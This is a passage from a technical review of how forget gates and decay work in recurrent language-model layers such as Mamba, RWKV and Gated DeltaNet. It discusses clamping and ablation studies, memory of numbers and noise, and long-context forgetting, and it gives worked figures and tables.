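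*Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (Amin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and input-dependent decay on tasks that require memory. The model keeps several states covering different stretches of the past and uses decay values to weight them. Computing these values from the input improved associative recall and selective copying. The gains were largest at long range, where the version with fixed values sometimes failed completely. This evidence is indirect because the decay values weight several states, whereas a retention factor multiplies a single state at every token. Still, it suggests that input-dependent decay may help recall more than its small advantage in average loss indicates.

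## What happens when a trained model's gates are ablated or clamped

To test what forget gates do in a trained model, researchers replace its retention factors with fixed values (clamping) or remove part of a layer (ablation), and measure how the output changes. Comparing separately trained models shows which kind of decay produces the better model, but reveals little about what the gates do once a model is trained.

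### What each setting tests

The value that replaces α determines what the experiment can show.

| Setting | Effect on the state | What a worse result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 at one token | Everything written before that token disappears | The model needed the earlier content |
| α = 1 at every token | Nothing fades | The model relies on forgetting |
| α at its average in each channel | Every token causes the same loss | The model relies on choosing when to forget |
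| log α multiplied by a constant c | Every half-life changes by a factor of 1/c | The model depends on the speed of forgetting |

Rescaling the decay by a constant c raises each retention factor to the power c. With c = 0, nothing fades. With c = 2, a retention factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.98 and the half-life halves. A very large c erases nearly everything at every token.

The constant used to clamp a gate should be based on the average of log α, because the ordinary mean of α gives too little weight to rare steps where the channel forgets much of its state. Clamping a gate at its ordinary mean can therefore lengthen the channel's memory as well as remove the gate's dependence on the text.

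### Two complications

Clamping Mamba's step size Δ affects both forgetting and the strength of the write, so a worse result could come from either. Setting A to 0 is a cleaner test. In the released code, this makes α = exp(ΔA) equal to 1 and leaves the write, Δ × B × x, unchanged.

The other complication, which affects every architecture, is that a clamp can push the state far outside the range that the rest of the model was trained on. If a channel has a constant retention factor of 0.9 and receives unrelated writes of equal size, its typical magnitude levels off at about 2.3 times that of a single write. With α clamped to 1, it reaches 64 times a single write after 4,096 tokens, which is about 28 times its usual magnitude. Normalising the output can correct the size, but the output still contains a mixture of thousands of old writes that did not occur in training.

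A bad result after clamping the gates can mean that the task requires forgetting, or only that the weights were trained to work with a state that decays. Training a new model without decay helps distinguish these explanations. RetNet, for example, became only moderately worse when trained without decay.

### Erasing the first fact in Mamba

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, set retention factors to 0 to find out where Mamba stores information from the beginning of a text. They used Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B, which have no attention layers. Each prompt listed facts such as "Mike likes Sara. Tom likes Diana." and ended with the beginning of one of them, such as "Mike likes", which the model was supposed to complete with "Sara". They tested 50 lists for each position of the queried fact.

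They first looked for channels with a long memory. For each entry of a channel's state, they multiplied the retention factors from the second token to the last token before the question. The product is the cumulative retention, the fraction of the first token's contribution that remains just before the question. A channel qualified if the cumulative retention was at least 0.7 for more than 70% of its entries, which means at least 12 of 16.

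Whether a channel's half-life counts as long depends on the length of the list. Keeping 70% to the end of the list requires a half-life of about 1.9 times the list's length, which is about 60 tokens for eight facts of four tokens each and about 1,000 tokens for 128 such facts. A channel whose half-life counts as long for a short list might still lose a fact within a few pages of text.

In Falcon Mamba, the qualifying channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. Airlangga and colleagues set the retention factors of the qualifying channels to 0 at the first fact in the three layers that had the most of them. Recall of that fact dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

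A token's retention factor scales only what earlier tokens wrote, so setting α = 0 erases those earlier writes but still lets the token's own write in, whereas they describe the intervention as blocking early information from entering the long-memory channels. If α is 0 at "Mike", "likes" and "Sara", the state after "Sara" contains only the write made at "Sara". If α is 0 only at "Mike", the first word of the text, the intervention has no effect because the state is still empty.

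Recall fell, so unless the code does more than the paper describes, the intervention must have erased something useful, such as what the channels had stored at "Mike" before "Sara". Setting α to 0 at the first token of the second fact would remove the whole first fact and nothing else. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these channels to remember the start of the list, but it doesn't show what they store.

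The random channels are also a weak control. Most of them have probably lost the first fact by the time the question comes, so erasing them early changes little. A stricter control would be to erase equally slow channels in other layers, which would show whether layer 17 has a special role or just contains many slow channels.

The effect was smaller in Mamba 1.4B. Intervening in a single layer lowered recall of the first fact by less than about 10 percentage points, so Airlangga and colleagues intervened in three layers and relaxed both thresholds to 0.5. They chose these settings for producing the largest drop, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it would on fresh data. With 32 facts, the drop was small, probably because the model rarely recalled the first fact even without the intervention.

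Pushing the state outside its usual range is not always harmful. Airlangga and colleagues also replaced the empty starting state of layer 31 in Falcon Mamba with random numbers between 0 and 1, which improved recall of facts in the middle of the list.

### Cutting the path between two tokens

Setting α to 0 cuts off all earlier tokens from all later ones. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used a method that can cut a single connection. An earlier token's contribution to a later output is the product of its write, its cumulative retention and the later token's read vector. Endy and colleagues computed this contribution for each pair of tokens and set it to 0 for the pairs they wanted to disconnect, in nine consecutive layers at a time. The retention factors don't change, so all other pairs remain connected.

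Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon Mamba all correctly completed 672 test sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The answer comes from the model's weights, not from the prompt, but the last token still needs information about the subject of the sentence. Cutting the path from the subject to the last token clearly lowered the probability of the right answer, most of all in layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2, a Transformer, showed the same pattern.

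Endy and colleagues then cut this path in only some of the channels, which they call features. They ranked the features in each layer by how slowly they decay and compared the slowest third with the fastest third. Cutting the path in the slowest third did almost as much damage as cutting it in all the features, while cutting it in the fastest third had little or no effect. This agrees with Airlangga and colleagues' finding that information from earlier tokens travels mainly through slow channels, and it suggests that the slow channels matter even in sentences of only a few words.

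However, the ranking uses only the trained matrix A, whereas the retention factor exp(ΔA) also depends on Δ. An entry with A = −1 and a typical Δ of 0.1 has a half-life of 7 tokens. An entry with A = −4 and a typical Δ of 0.001 has a half-life of 173 tokens, even though it ranks as faster. The "slow" third may therefore include some channels that forget quickly in practice. Endy and colleagues call this part of their analysis correlational.

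One of their results shows that such interventions can be hard to interpret. In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. They found this surprising and left it for future work. The cut may be distorting the output, since the model is unlikely to compute a nearly perfect answer and then degrade it.

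### Copying with the decay switched off

Lindqvist and Orvieto ran the clearest test of α = 1 in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained one-layer models to read 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 and then reproduce them in order. During reproduction, the model receives the correct previous token at each step and its state is frozen, so decay acts only while the model reads the original sequence. All the models had the same state size, eight heads with 128 × 128 numbers each.

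After training, they fixed every retention factor at 1 without retraining and measured the accuracy again.

| Model | Decay | Channels with a half-life below one token | Accuracy with learned decay | Accuracy with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | – | 91.4% | – |
| DeltaNet | none | – | 90.4% | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | scalar | 0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | scalar | 0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
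| Gated linear attention | vector | 30.7% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | vector | 43.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |

The clamp changes nothing in the models with scalar decay because they had already learned to forget almost nothing. The half-lives exceed a billion tokens in Gated DeltaNet and are about 200,000 tokens in the scalar version of gated linear attention, apart from one head at about 10,000. Copying random text gives a model no reason to forget, and a single gate per head could evidently learn not to.

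The vector gates split the channels into two groups. In the fast group, the median retention factor is about 0.000007 in gated linear attention and 0.00000001 in KDA, so the channels lose almost everything at each token. Nearly all the other channels keep at least 95.8% of a write over the whole sequence, a half-life of at least 66,000 tokens. Fewer than 0.4% of the channels fall in between. Every head has some fast channels, which leaves about 89 usable channels out of 128 in gated linear attention and 72 in KDA.

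Losing these channels is enough to explain most of the low accuracy. If accuracy fell in proportion to the share of slow channels, gated linear attention would reach about 63% and KDA about 51%, close to the measured 66.8% and 48.5%. The vector version of gated linear attention also copies the first eighth of the sequence almost as well as the last eighth (65.9% and 67.7%), whereas gradual decay would have lowered accuracy on the early tokens much more.

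Switching off a harmful decay makes the models even worse because the layer learned its keys and queries while the fast channels were practically empty. With α = 1, these channels fill with thousands of writes, and the queries retrieve this unwanted content along with the rest. KDA probably degrades more because its delta rule reads the state before each write, so the unwanted content in the fast channels can also corrupt what the layer stores in the slow ones.

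This experiment shows that clamping a trained model's gates can be misleading. With α = 1, KDA has the same update rule as DeltaNet, and gated linear attention has the same one as plain linear attention. Yet DeltaNet reaches 90.4% when trained without decay, while the clamped KDA reaches 0.4%. The low score shows only that KDA's other weights had come to depend on forgetting, so it isn't evidence about whether copying requires forgetting.

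Lindqvist and Orvieto conclude that the vector gates failed to learn long retention in many channels. A plausible reason is that a channel with a retention factor near 0 gets almost no training signal from earlier tokens, so it has little chance of learning to retain more. They analysed only one trained copy of each model, so the exact shares of fast channels could differ in another run. Forgetting is more useful on ordinary text than on random tokens, so a scalar gate trained on ordinary text would probably not be so close to 1, and the same clamp could hurt performance substantially.

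### Rescaled decay in RWKV-4

RWKV-4 is well suited to such tests because its decay is a trained constant for each channel and is separate from the write. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, Balasubramanian (2026) tested a 169-million-parameter model with the decay removed, with decay so steep that only the most recent token survived, and with the learned rates rescaled to values in between. Each test reran the whole model, so that a change in one layer could affect the layers above it.

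The experiment measured how strongly the model concentrates on individual earlier tokens. With the learned decay, this concentration first exceeds a threshold of 0.20 halfway through the layers. Without decay, it does so after only 17% of the layers, but its peak rises only from 0.28 to 0.288. With heavy decay the peak is 0.083, and with the steepest decay the concentration is 0.015 in every layer. The measure seems to capture how much of a whole passage's reading goes to the same token. With the steepest decay, each position reads only the token next to it, so no single token can dominate.

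Decay also changes which tokens have the most influence. Balasubramanian correlated each token's influence on later outputs with the size of its key and with how recent it was.

| Decay | Correlation with key size | Correlation with recency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Learned | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With heavier decay, the correlation with recency rises towards 0.43. This fits RWKV-4's formula, in which a large key can offset decay. In the trained model, key size and decay have about equal influence.

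But Balasubramanian did not report how well the clamped model predicts text. The experiment therefore shows how decay directs the model towards recent tokens, but not how much the model benefits. Balasubramanian also notes that the extreme settings put the model in conditions it was not trained under.

Rescaling the decay rates affects channels unequally. In the same 169-million-parameter model, Peng and colleagues found several channels in the last layers with retention factors very close or equal to 1. A retention factor of 1 means a decay rate of 0, which stays 0 when doubled, so these channels keep their content under almost any rescaling.

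In another experiment, Peng and colleagues studied a 430-million-parameter RWKV-4 model without changing its decay. They restored saved activations at one layer and token at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer, "Paris", to a question about the Eiffel Tower. The model retrieved the fact in layer 4, just after reading "The Eiffel", and layer 20 mostly carried it forward to where the model needed it. The model uses its carried state here, but the experiment doesn't show how slow the decay has to be for this to work. There seems to be no published test that clamps the decay of RWKV-5, 6 or 7 and measures recall.

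### Replacing a gate by its average

Few tests fix α at its average. Gangavarapu and colleagues froze the erase and write gates of two delta-rule models at their averages, but not the decay gate. The closest test for decay is another experiment by Balasubramanian, which replaced Mamba's Δ with its average. In the original models, which had 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the concentration on individual tokens peaked between 0.22 and 0.31. With a constant Δ, it almost disappeared.

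Balasubramanian concludes that Mamba's selectivity causes the concentration. But a constant Δ makes both the retention factors and the writes more alike, and the writes may well matter more. A token enters the state with strength Δ times B, and the layers where Δ varied most also had the most concentration. Freezing Δ only in exp(ΔA) and leaving it free in the write would test this. Balasubramanian's experiment also applies to weights reconstructed from the model's internal values, and it doesn't measure prediction or recall. Whether a trained Mamba model needs to adjust its forgetting from token to token therefore remains open.

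### Why scaling activations is not a gate test

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that amplifying "delta-sensitive" activations improved seven models, mostly from the Mamba family, by an average of 8.27% on six benchmarks without retraining. Despite the name, this is not an intervention on Δ.

In Mamba-130M, they chose layer 20 of 24 because their analysis pointed to a bottleneck there. They recorded 768 activations of its state space block on a large collection of text and called the 668 that varied most "delta-sensitive", assuming that strong variation reflects changes in Δ. They then set each of these activations to 0 in turn. If this lowered next-token prediction accuracy by more than 2%, they multiplied the activation by 5 from then on. They doubled another 155 activations whose removal made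 little difference.

This multiplication happens after the recurrence, so it does not change the layer's retention factors or write strength. If an output is 30% old content and 70% new content, multiplying it by 5 leaves those shares unchanged and only increases the output's influence on the rest of the model. Any gain therefore shows that the layer's output was too weak for the benchmarks, not that the layer forgot too much or too little.

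The gain itself is also uncertain. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% but gives 17.5% as the largest improvement on any benchmark. It reports that largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but another of its tables lists 72.5% on IFEval both with and without the amplification. In the same table, amplifying "high-variance" activations lowers the score to 33.5%, although the authors use high variance to identify delta-sensitive activations.

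Mohan and colleagues trace much of the bottleneck to part of the gate, the bias that Mamba adds when it computes Δ. The amplification does not change this bias. Changing it directly would test the gate, though it would again affect both forgetting and writing. In their conference slides, Mohan and colleagues locate a similar bottleneck between 83% and 90% of the way through five Mamba models of different sizes.

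### Removing and exchanging states in hybrid models

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied what recurrent layers contribute in models that also have full-attention layers, including Qwen3.5 with Gated DeltaNet and Granite 4.0 with Mamba-2. Their prompt lists eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asks for the value of one key.

Qwen3.5-9B has 24 recurrent layers in blocks of three, with a full-attention layer after each block. When Zeng and colleagues set the output of the first block to 0, accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. When they did the same to the fifth block, accuracy stayed at 100%, although the next full-attention layer's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later full-attention layers compensated for this drop.

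They then ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the recurrent states of the fifth block from one run into the other. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the prompt that the copied states came from. The state of this block therefore carries the key that the model has to look up, and the full-attention layers find the matching value.

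A clamp that leaves accuracy unchanged can also be misleading. The fifth block's state normally decides the answer, yet removing the block seemed to do no harm because the model had a backup. Backups are less common in small models. Removing the corresponding block lowered accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in the smallest Granite model. In large models, tests of the gates should therefore check the attention or the model's confidence as well as the final answer.

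The exchange of states also suggests that this task needs little retention. Zeng and colleagues began the model's answer with "The value of mango is", so the key appears only a few tokens before the model has to give the value. A half-life of a few tokens would be enough to retain the key until then. The full-attention layers can look up the list, however far back it is. This may be one reason a hybrid can work well with mostly short half-lives, like those Li and colleagues measured in Qwen3.8-27B.

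Other ablations of hybrids are coarser. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), for example, removes whole recurrent or attention components from two models with 521 and 752 million parameters. Removing a component removes its writes, reads and decay together. No published study seems to have clamped the retention factors of a large hybrid while leaving the rest of the layer intact, so there is no direct evidence of how much these models depend on their forget gates.

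## Which tokens are forgotten, and which tokens cause the forgetting

A forget gate computes its retention factor from the current token but applies it only to information stored from earlier tokens. The tokens that cause the model to forget are therefore usually not the ones it forgets.

### A token's own gate does not decide how long it lasts

Suppose a head with scalar decay reads "Room 42 is free. Anyway, Ben called". The table gives invented gate values for the first six words, ignoring punctuation. The last two columns show what remains just after the head reads "Ben".

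| Token | Retention factor at this token | Strength of its write | Share of the write left | Strength left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.9 | 1 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 42 | 0.3 | 1 | 14% | 0.14 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.1 | 14% | 0.01 |
| free | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16% | 0.13 |
| Anyway | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The low retention factor at "42" reduces only what is left of "Room". If it were 1 instead of 0.3, the share left of "Room" would rise from 4% to 14%, while the share left of "42" would stay at 14%. "42" fades mainly because the gate at "Anyway" cuts everything stored before it to a fifth. The word "is" has the highest retention factor in the table, but almost nothing of it remains because the head wrote it weakly.

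When a layer reads a token, it can influence how long the token lasts by writing it strongly or weakly and by using a key that places it in channels that decay slowly or quickly. Later tokens also affect how long it lasts, because the gate computes the retention factors from them.

In Mamba, a large Δ both writes the current token more strongly and erases more of the existing state, so the tokens stored best are often the ones that erase the most information about earlier tokens.

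Scalar decay also cannot remove a recent token while sparing an older one. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who types c, a and t, deletes the t with backspace, and then types r. A forget gate can suppress the t only by taking a low value at the backspace, which also suppresses the c and the a. The example concerns the Forgetting Transformer, which adds forget gates to ordinary attention, but scalar decay in a recurrent state has the same limitation.

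Liu's alternative gives each attention head a running total that can rise as well as fall. A stored token loses weight only if the total later drops below what it was at that token, so a backspace can remove the t in "cat" and leave the c and the a. In a test with sequences of this kind, one-layer models with Liu's method succeeded in 14 of 15 training runs, while those with a forget gate succeeded in none. The method needs a separate record of every token, which a Transformer keeps. A recurrent state with the delta rule could do something similar if the backspace produced the same key as the t.

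In ordinary training, the gate has to learn which tokens make earlier content obsolete from prediction errors, without direct labels. *SurgicalMamba* (2026) describes a model for surgical videos in which annotators have marked where one phase ends and the next begins. Training uses these marks, which ordinary text rarely has, to teach the model when to release old content.

### What Mamba loses from short texts

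In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct texts from Mamba's state to find out which tokens it forgets. A pretrained Mamba read between 4 and 256 tokens. A second Mamba, the decoder, started from the first one's final state and had to reproduce the text. That state included the recurrent state and the last few inputs, which Mamba keeps for a short convolution.

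They trained the decoders on 282 million tokens from the Pile, the dataset Mamba was trained on, but left Mamba unchanged. The test therefore shows what Mamba stores after its usual training, rather than what it could learn to store. They used a separate decoder for each text length, and the models ranged from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

One of their measures, the omission rate, is the share of a token's occurrences in the original that are missing from the reconstruction. If "42" occurs four times in the original and three times in the reconstruction, its omission rate is 25%. For whole texts they used ROUGE F1, which measures the overlap between the two versions and reaches 100 when the versions match. The smallest model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256.

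A lack of storage is unlikely to explain this decline, because even the smallest model's recurrent state has about 590,000 numbers, or 2,304 for each of the 256 tokens.

Numbers were omitted most often. In newspaper texts of 256 tokens, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of them, and the largest model's omitted 22.7%. Determiners such as "the" had the lowest omission rate. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at rates of 35.8% and 12.3% for the same two models. The wrong numbers were usually far from the true ones. They typically had two or three characters, two of which needed correcting, and in the smallest model they differed from the true number by 8.4 times its size on average.

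The next table shows how well the smallest model's decoder reconstructed different kinds of text at 256 tokens.

| Text | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The same content in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics exercises (DM Mathematics) | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

Code from GitHub scored about as well as web pages, legal documents and medical papers, so Mamba does not seem to have a general problem with technical text. The most frequently omitted tokens include many numbers and single letters, but also "Suppose", "List" and "What". These words open many of the questions in DM Mathematics, so the decoder probably lost whole stretches of these exercises, including the common words.

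### Why numbers are hard to reconstruct

Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers because each one is rare in its training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner. They also found that the smallest model's reconstructions omitted more tokens from texts with higher perplexity, which are harder for the model to predict.

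Rarity cannot fully explain which tokens are forgotten. In the largest model, the reconstructions omitted punctuation more often than adjectives, although each distinct punctuation mark occurred 584 times in the sample and each adjective only 130 times.

More fundamentally, the decoder is itself a language model, so it can often predict "the" from the surrounding words even if the state has kept no trace of it, but it cannot predict a telephone number. A low omission rate may therefore mean that the state kept a token or that the token was easy to predict. The omission rate also does not account for position, so a "the" in the wrong place still counts as retained. Both effects make common words look better preserved than they are.

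The decoder can also fail to read information that is present. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the effect too small to overturn their findings, since their method reproduces earlier results on text length and model size. In one of their own tests, however, the text was a single token repeated many times, and the decoder nearly always produced the right token but usually did not stop repeating it, even though every text it had trained on was exactly as long as the test text. The model with 790 million parameters also beat the one with 1.4 billion at two text lengths despite its smaller state, which again suggests that the decoder affects the results.

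The design also makes it hard to study the effect of distance. In a text of 256 tokens, the model has to remember the first token while it reads 255 others, but the decoder writes that token out immediately. The model reads the last token just before decoding starts, but has to remember it while the decoder writes 255 others. Every token therefore spends the same total number of steps in the two states, although the decoder can learn to decay more slowly. The paper's results on position are also contradictory. According to the text, early tokens are lost up to six times as often as late ones, but according to a figure caption, later positions have more errors.

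The results still suggest that small Mamba models don't reliably remember exact numbers, even over a few hundred tokens. But the study did not record retention factors. A number might disappear because the layer wrote it weakly, because its key placed it in fast-decaying channels, or because later tokens erased it. Comparing the write strength and cumulative retention of numbers with those of other words would distinguish these causes.

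### Repetition lowers Mamba's step size

To see what triggers forgetting, Airlangga and colleagues measured Δ while Mamba read artificial sequences of 64 tokens. In each sequence, a token recurred every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 positions, with an interval of 64 meaning that nothing repeats.

The average Δ was smallest when the token recurred quickly and rose as the interval between occurrences grew. The plotted averages range from roughly 0.05 to 0.25, which correspond to half-lives of about 14 and 3 tokens for an entry with A = −1. Quick repetition therefore makes Mamba forget more slowly. This makes sense because a token that keeps recurring adds little new information, so there is no need to replace what the layer has stored.

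The result conflicts with the paper's summary that repetition increases forgetting. The caption for the per-layer plots also contradicts the text by linking longer intervals to smaller Δ, but the plotted values agree with the text.

Airlangga and colleagues based their claim on their recall test with lists of facts. Falcon Mamba recalled the middle of the list worse when every fact used the verb "likes" than when each fact had a different verb. A small Δ could cause this without faster forgetting, because it also weakens the write, so the model may have stored the repetitive facts weakly from the start. Airlangga and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its history and less on new input, which is close to this explanation.

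Their measurements of how much each token contributes to the final state fit this explanation too. Early tokens contributed more in sequences without repetition, even though Δ was larger there and the state should have decayed faster. A larger Δ also makes the write stronger, which can outweigh the extra decay in slow channels. With A = −0.01, for example, a Δ of 0.25 still leaves 86% of a write after 60 tokens, and the write is five times as strong as with a Δ of 0.05.

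Δ may not be why recall is worse on the repetitive lists. In the lists with different verbs, a question such as "Mike loves" contains two clues to the right fact, the name and the verb. In the repetitive lists, only the name helps. Measuring Δ at the names in both kinds of list would show whether the model writes the repetitive facts more weakly, but the paper measured it only on the artificial sequences.

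In another test, inserting 192 or 384 random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall at every position, most clearly for the latest facts. We would expect this if unpredictable tokens have a large Δ, since they would then erase more of the list, although their writes would also interfere with it.

### Skipping noise

A filler token should erase nothing from the state and add little to it. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) tested how well different models learn this. They generated sequences from an artificial grammar in which one visible symbol can stand for many hidden states. At each symbol, the model must use the preceding symbols to identify the hidden state.

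In the plain version of the task, the symbols follow each other directly. In the version with noise, ten random vectors follow each symbol at test time, and a model can recognise these vectors without context. In the hardest version, each symbol is followed by a genuine symbol that cannot occur at that point in the grammar, so the model needs context to identify what to ignore. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models (67 to 90 million parameters) and the state size of each recurrent layer.

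| Model | Numbers in the state | No gaps | Noise | Misplaced symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 105,000 | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Gated linear attention | 52,000 | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | 166,000 | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 332,000 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 210,000 | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 210,000 | 87% | 74% | 61% |
| Transformer | grows with the text | 86% | 77% | 67% |

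Gated DeltaProduct extends Gated DeltaNet by making several delta-rule corrections at each token.

DeltaNet, which has no decay, does worst on all three tasks. Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute this to its lack of fast forgetting. They attribute the weak results of gated linear attention to its separate control of forgetting and writing. In Mamba, a small Δ is enough to skip a token, whereas gated linear attention has to learn a high retention factor and a weak write separately.

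The evidence for fast forgetting is the stronger of the two. DeltaNet does worse than gated linear attention, even though DeltaNet's state is twice as large. Gated DeltaNet adds decay and is 22 to 37 points more accurate than DeltaNet, but its state is also twice the size of DeltaNet's.

The case for tying writing to forgetting is weaker. Gated linear attention has the smallest state, less than a sixth the size of Mamba-2's, and its gate makes very low retention factors hard to reach. It performs as well as Mamba-2 with noise, although the Mamba-2 model in that test was somewhat smaller.

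The scores also depend on more than how well a model ignores noise. DeltaNet and gated linear attention already do worst without any gaps. Adding noise lowers their scores by 9 and 7 points, compared with 18 for Mamba and 25 for Mamba-2. They therefore seem to struggle more with using context to identify the hidden states than with ignoring noise.

Longer gaps are a harder test of whether a model skips noise. When Bouhadjar and colleagues trained models on gaps of up to 10 noise tokens and tested them on gaps of up to 100, every model got worse. Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct declined least, Mamba-2 declined more steeply than Mamba, and the Transformer fell almost to chance. Gradual loss of state may explain part of the decline in recurrent models, since losing 1% at each noise token matters little over 10 tokens but adds up over 100. Training on short gaps does little to correct such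 a small loss.

Learning to skip noise over long distances is also difficult because low retention factors weaken the training signal that could raise them. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, studied this problem in small LSTMs and gated recurrent units, a simpler design with two gates. Each sequence had an informative token at each end and noise in between, and the correct label depended on both informative tokens. On long sequences, accuracy fell to about 50%, which the networks could reach by using only one informative token and guessing. Moving both informative tokens into the last ten positions in 20% of the training sequences raised accuracy on the original long test to about 90% or more.

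The short examples helped because the same gate weights apply at every position, so a gate that learns to ignore noise over ten tokens can also ignore it over longer distances. When Fan and colleagues gave short examples for only one group of informative tokens, accuracy on the other group also improved, but by less. The networks had only ten hidden units, and a large language model's training text is already full of short dependencies, so it is unclear how much such a model would gain from added short examples.

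### Letting a token set its own rate of decay

Wertheimer, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Pruning Transformer*, describe a forget gate that acts on the token from which the model computes it. They call it the key-aware forget gate, because each stored key has its own rate of decay. It is part of Universal Attention, a form of Transformer attention in which the weight of stored tokens can fade. When the model reads token i, it multiplies the remaining weight of an earlier token j by

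α_ij = 1 − (g_i × h_j × s_ij)^(1/3)

The number g_i comes from the current token, as in an ordinary forget gate, and h_j comes from the stored token. The similarity s_ij is the square of the dot product of their keys, or 0 if the dot product is negative. The similarity term acts somewhat like the delta rule, since a new token mainly weakens stored tokens with similar keys. All three numbers lie between 0 and 1, and higher values cause more forgetting.

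Suppose g_i is 0.5 and s_ij is 0.01 at every step. A stored token with h_j = 0.9 keeps 83.5% of its weight at each step and has less than 3% left after 20 steps. A token with h_j = 0.001 keeps 98.3% at each step and has 71% left after 20. If h_j is 0, the token keeps its full weight regardless of which tokens come later.

A fixed-size recurrent state cannot do this directly, because it has no separate entry for token j. The nearest equivalent is a key that writes the token to channels that decay slowly or quickly. Universal Attention works on a Transformer's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and saves memory by deleting entries that have almost fully decayed.

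*Cache What Lasts* (2025) had already used an idea similar to the key-aware gate to decide which tokens to delete from a Transformer's cache, although Wertheimer and colleagues present the gate as new. The model gives each token a retention factor β when it enters the cache, and the token's weight after n more tokens is β^n. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) puts these factors on a common scale across layers and heads, so that the model can delete the least useful entries anywhere in the cache. Both methods fix the factor when the token enters the cache, whereas in Universal Attention later tokens still affect how fast a stored token fades.

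To measure what each part contributes, Wertheimer and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy at finding a single item in a long text.

| Parts in the model | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.6% | 94.2% | 58.4% |
| Without the key-aware gate | 76.4% | 83.2% | 22.2% |
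| Without the ordinary gate | 99.3% | 88.5% | 54.9% |
| Without similarity | 97.3% | 59.9% | 26.6% |
| Key-aware gate only | 96.8% | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Ordinary gate only | 90.4% | 68.7% | 40.0% |
| Similarity only | 82.3% | 85.4% | 56.3% |

Removing the key-aware gate lowers the score by 23.2, 11.0 and 36.2 points, while removing the ordinary gate lowers it by at most 5.7. These drops probably overstate the value of the key-aware gate. At 4K and 16K tokens, the model with both the ordinary gate and similarity does worse than models with either alone, perhaps because the two combine badly or because results vary a lot between training runs. In a more direct comparison, with each gate used on its own, the key-aware gate beats the ordinary one by 6 points at 4K tokens and 15 at 16K, but loses by 3 at 8K.

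After training on 50 billion tokens, the full model averaged 50.3% at 4K tokens on RULER, a wider set of long-text tests. An ordinary Transformer scored 40.8% and Mamba-2 scored 25.0%. The full model's cache was 21 megabytes, about the same size as Mamba-2's state and about a seventh the size of the ordinary Transformer's cache.

It did much worse on tasks that combine information from many places in a text, such as finding the most common words. There it scored 5.7%, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary Transformer and 18.1% for Mamba-2. The score was just as low when the model kept every cache entry, so deleting entries is not the cause. In such tasks, no single occurrence of a word looks important when the model reads it, so a gate that evaluates each token on arrival is unlikely to preserve it.

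## Long-context failure from forgetting too much

A model can lose the beginning of a long text from its state even if no single token removes much. Gu and Dao trained their original Mamba models on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and the models' predictions become far worse on much longer texts. *MambaExtend* (Azizi, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the perplexity of Mamba 1.4B on texts from the Pile rose from 4.3 at 2,000 tokens to 260 at 32,000 and 6,304 at 64,000.

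### How small losses add up

Each retention factor in Mamba is exp(ΔA), with A negative. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the cumulative retention at token t of what token s wrote is

exp(−|A| × (Δ_{s+1} + Δ_{s+2} + … + Δ_t))

Training fixes |A|, but the sum of the step sizes grows with every token because Δ never reaches zero.

In an untrained Mamba layer, the state entry that decays slowest starts with A = −1 and an average step of 0.001. Over 2,000 tokens, the steps add up to 2, and exp(−2), or 13.5%, of the first write survives. Over 60,000 tokens, they add up to 60, and the surviving share is exp(−60), or about 10^(−26). Making the text n times as long raises the surviving share to the nth power.

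| Share left after 2,000 tokens | After 8,000 | After 16,000 | After 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.03% | practically none | practically none |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | practically none |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 4% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 74% |

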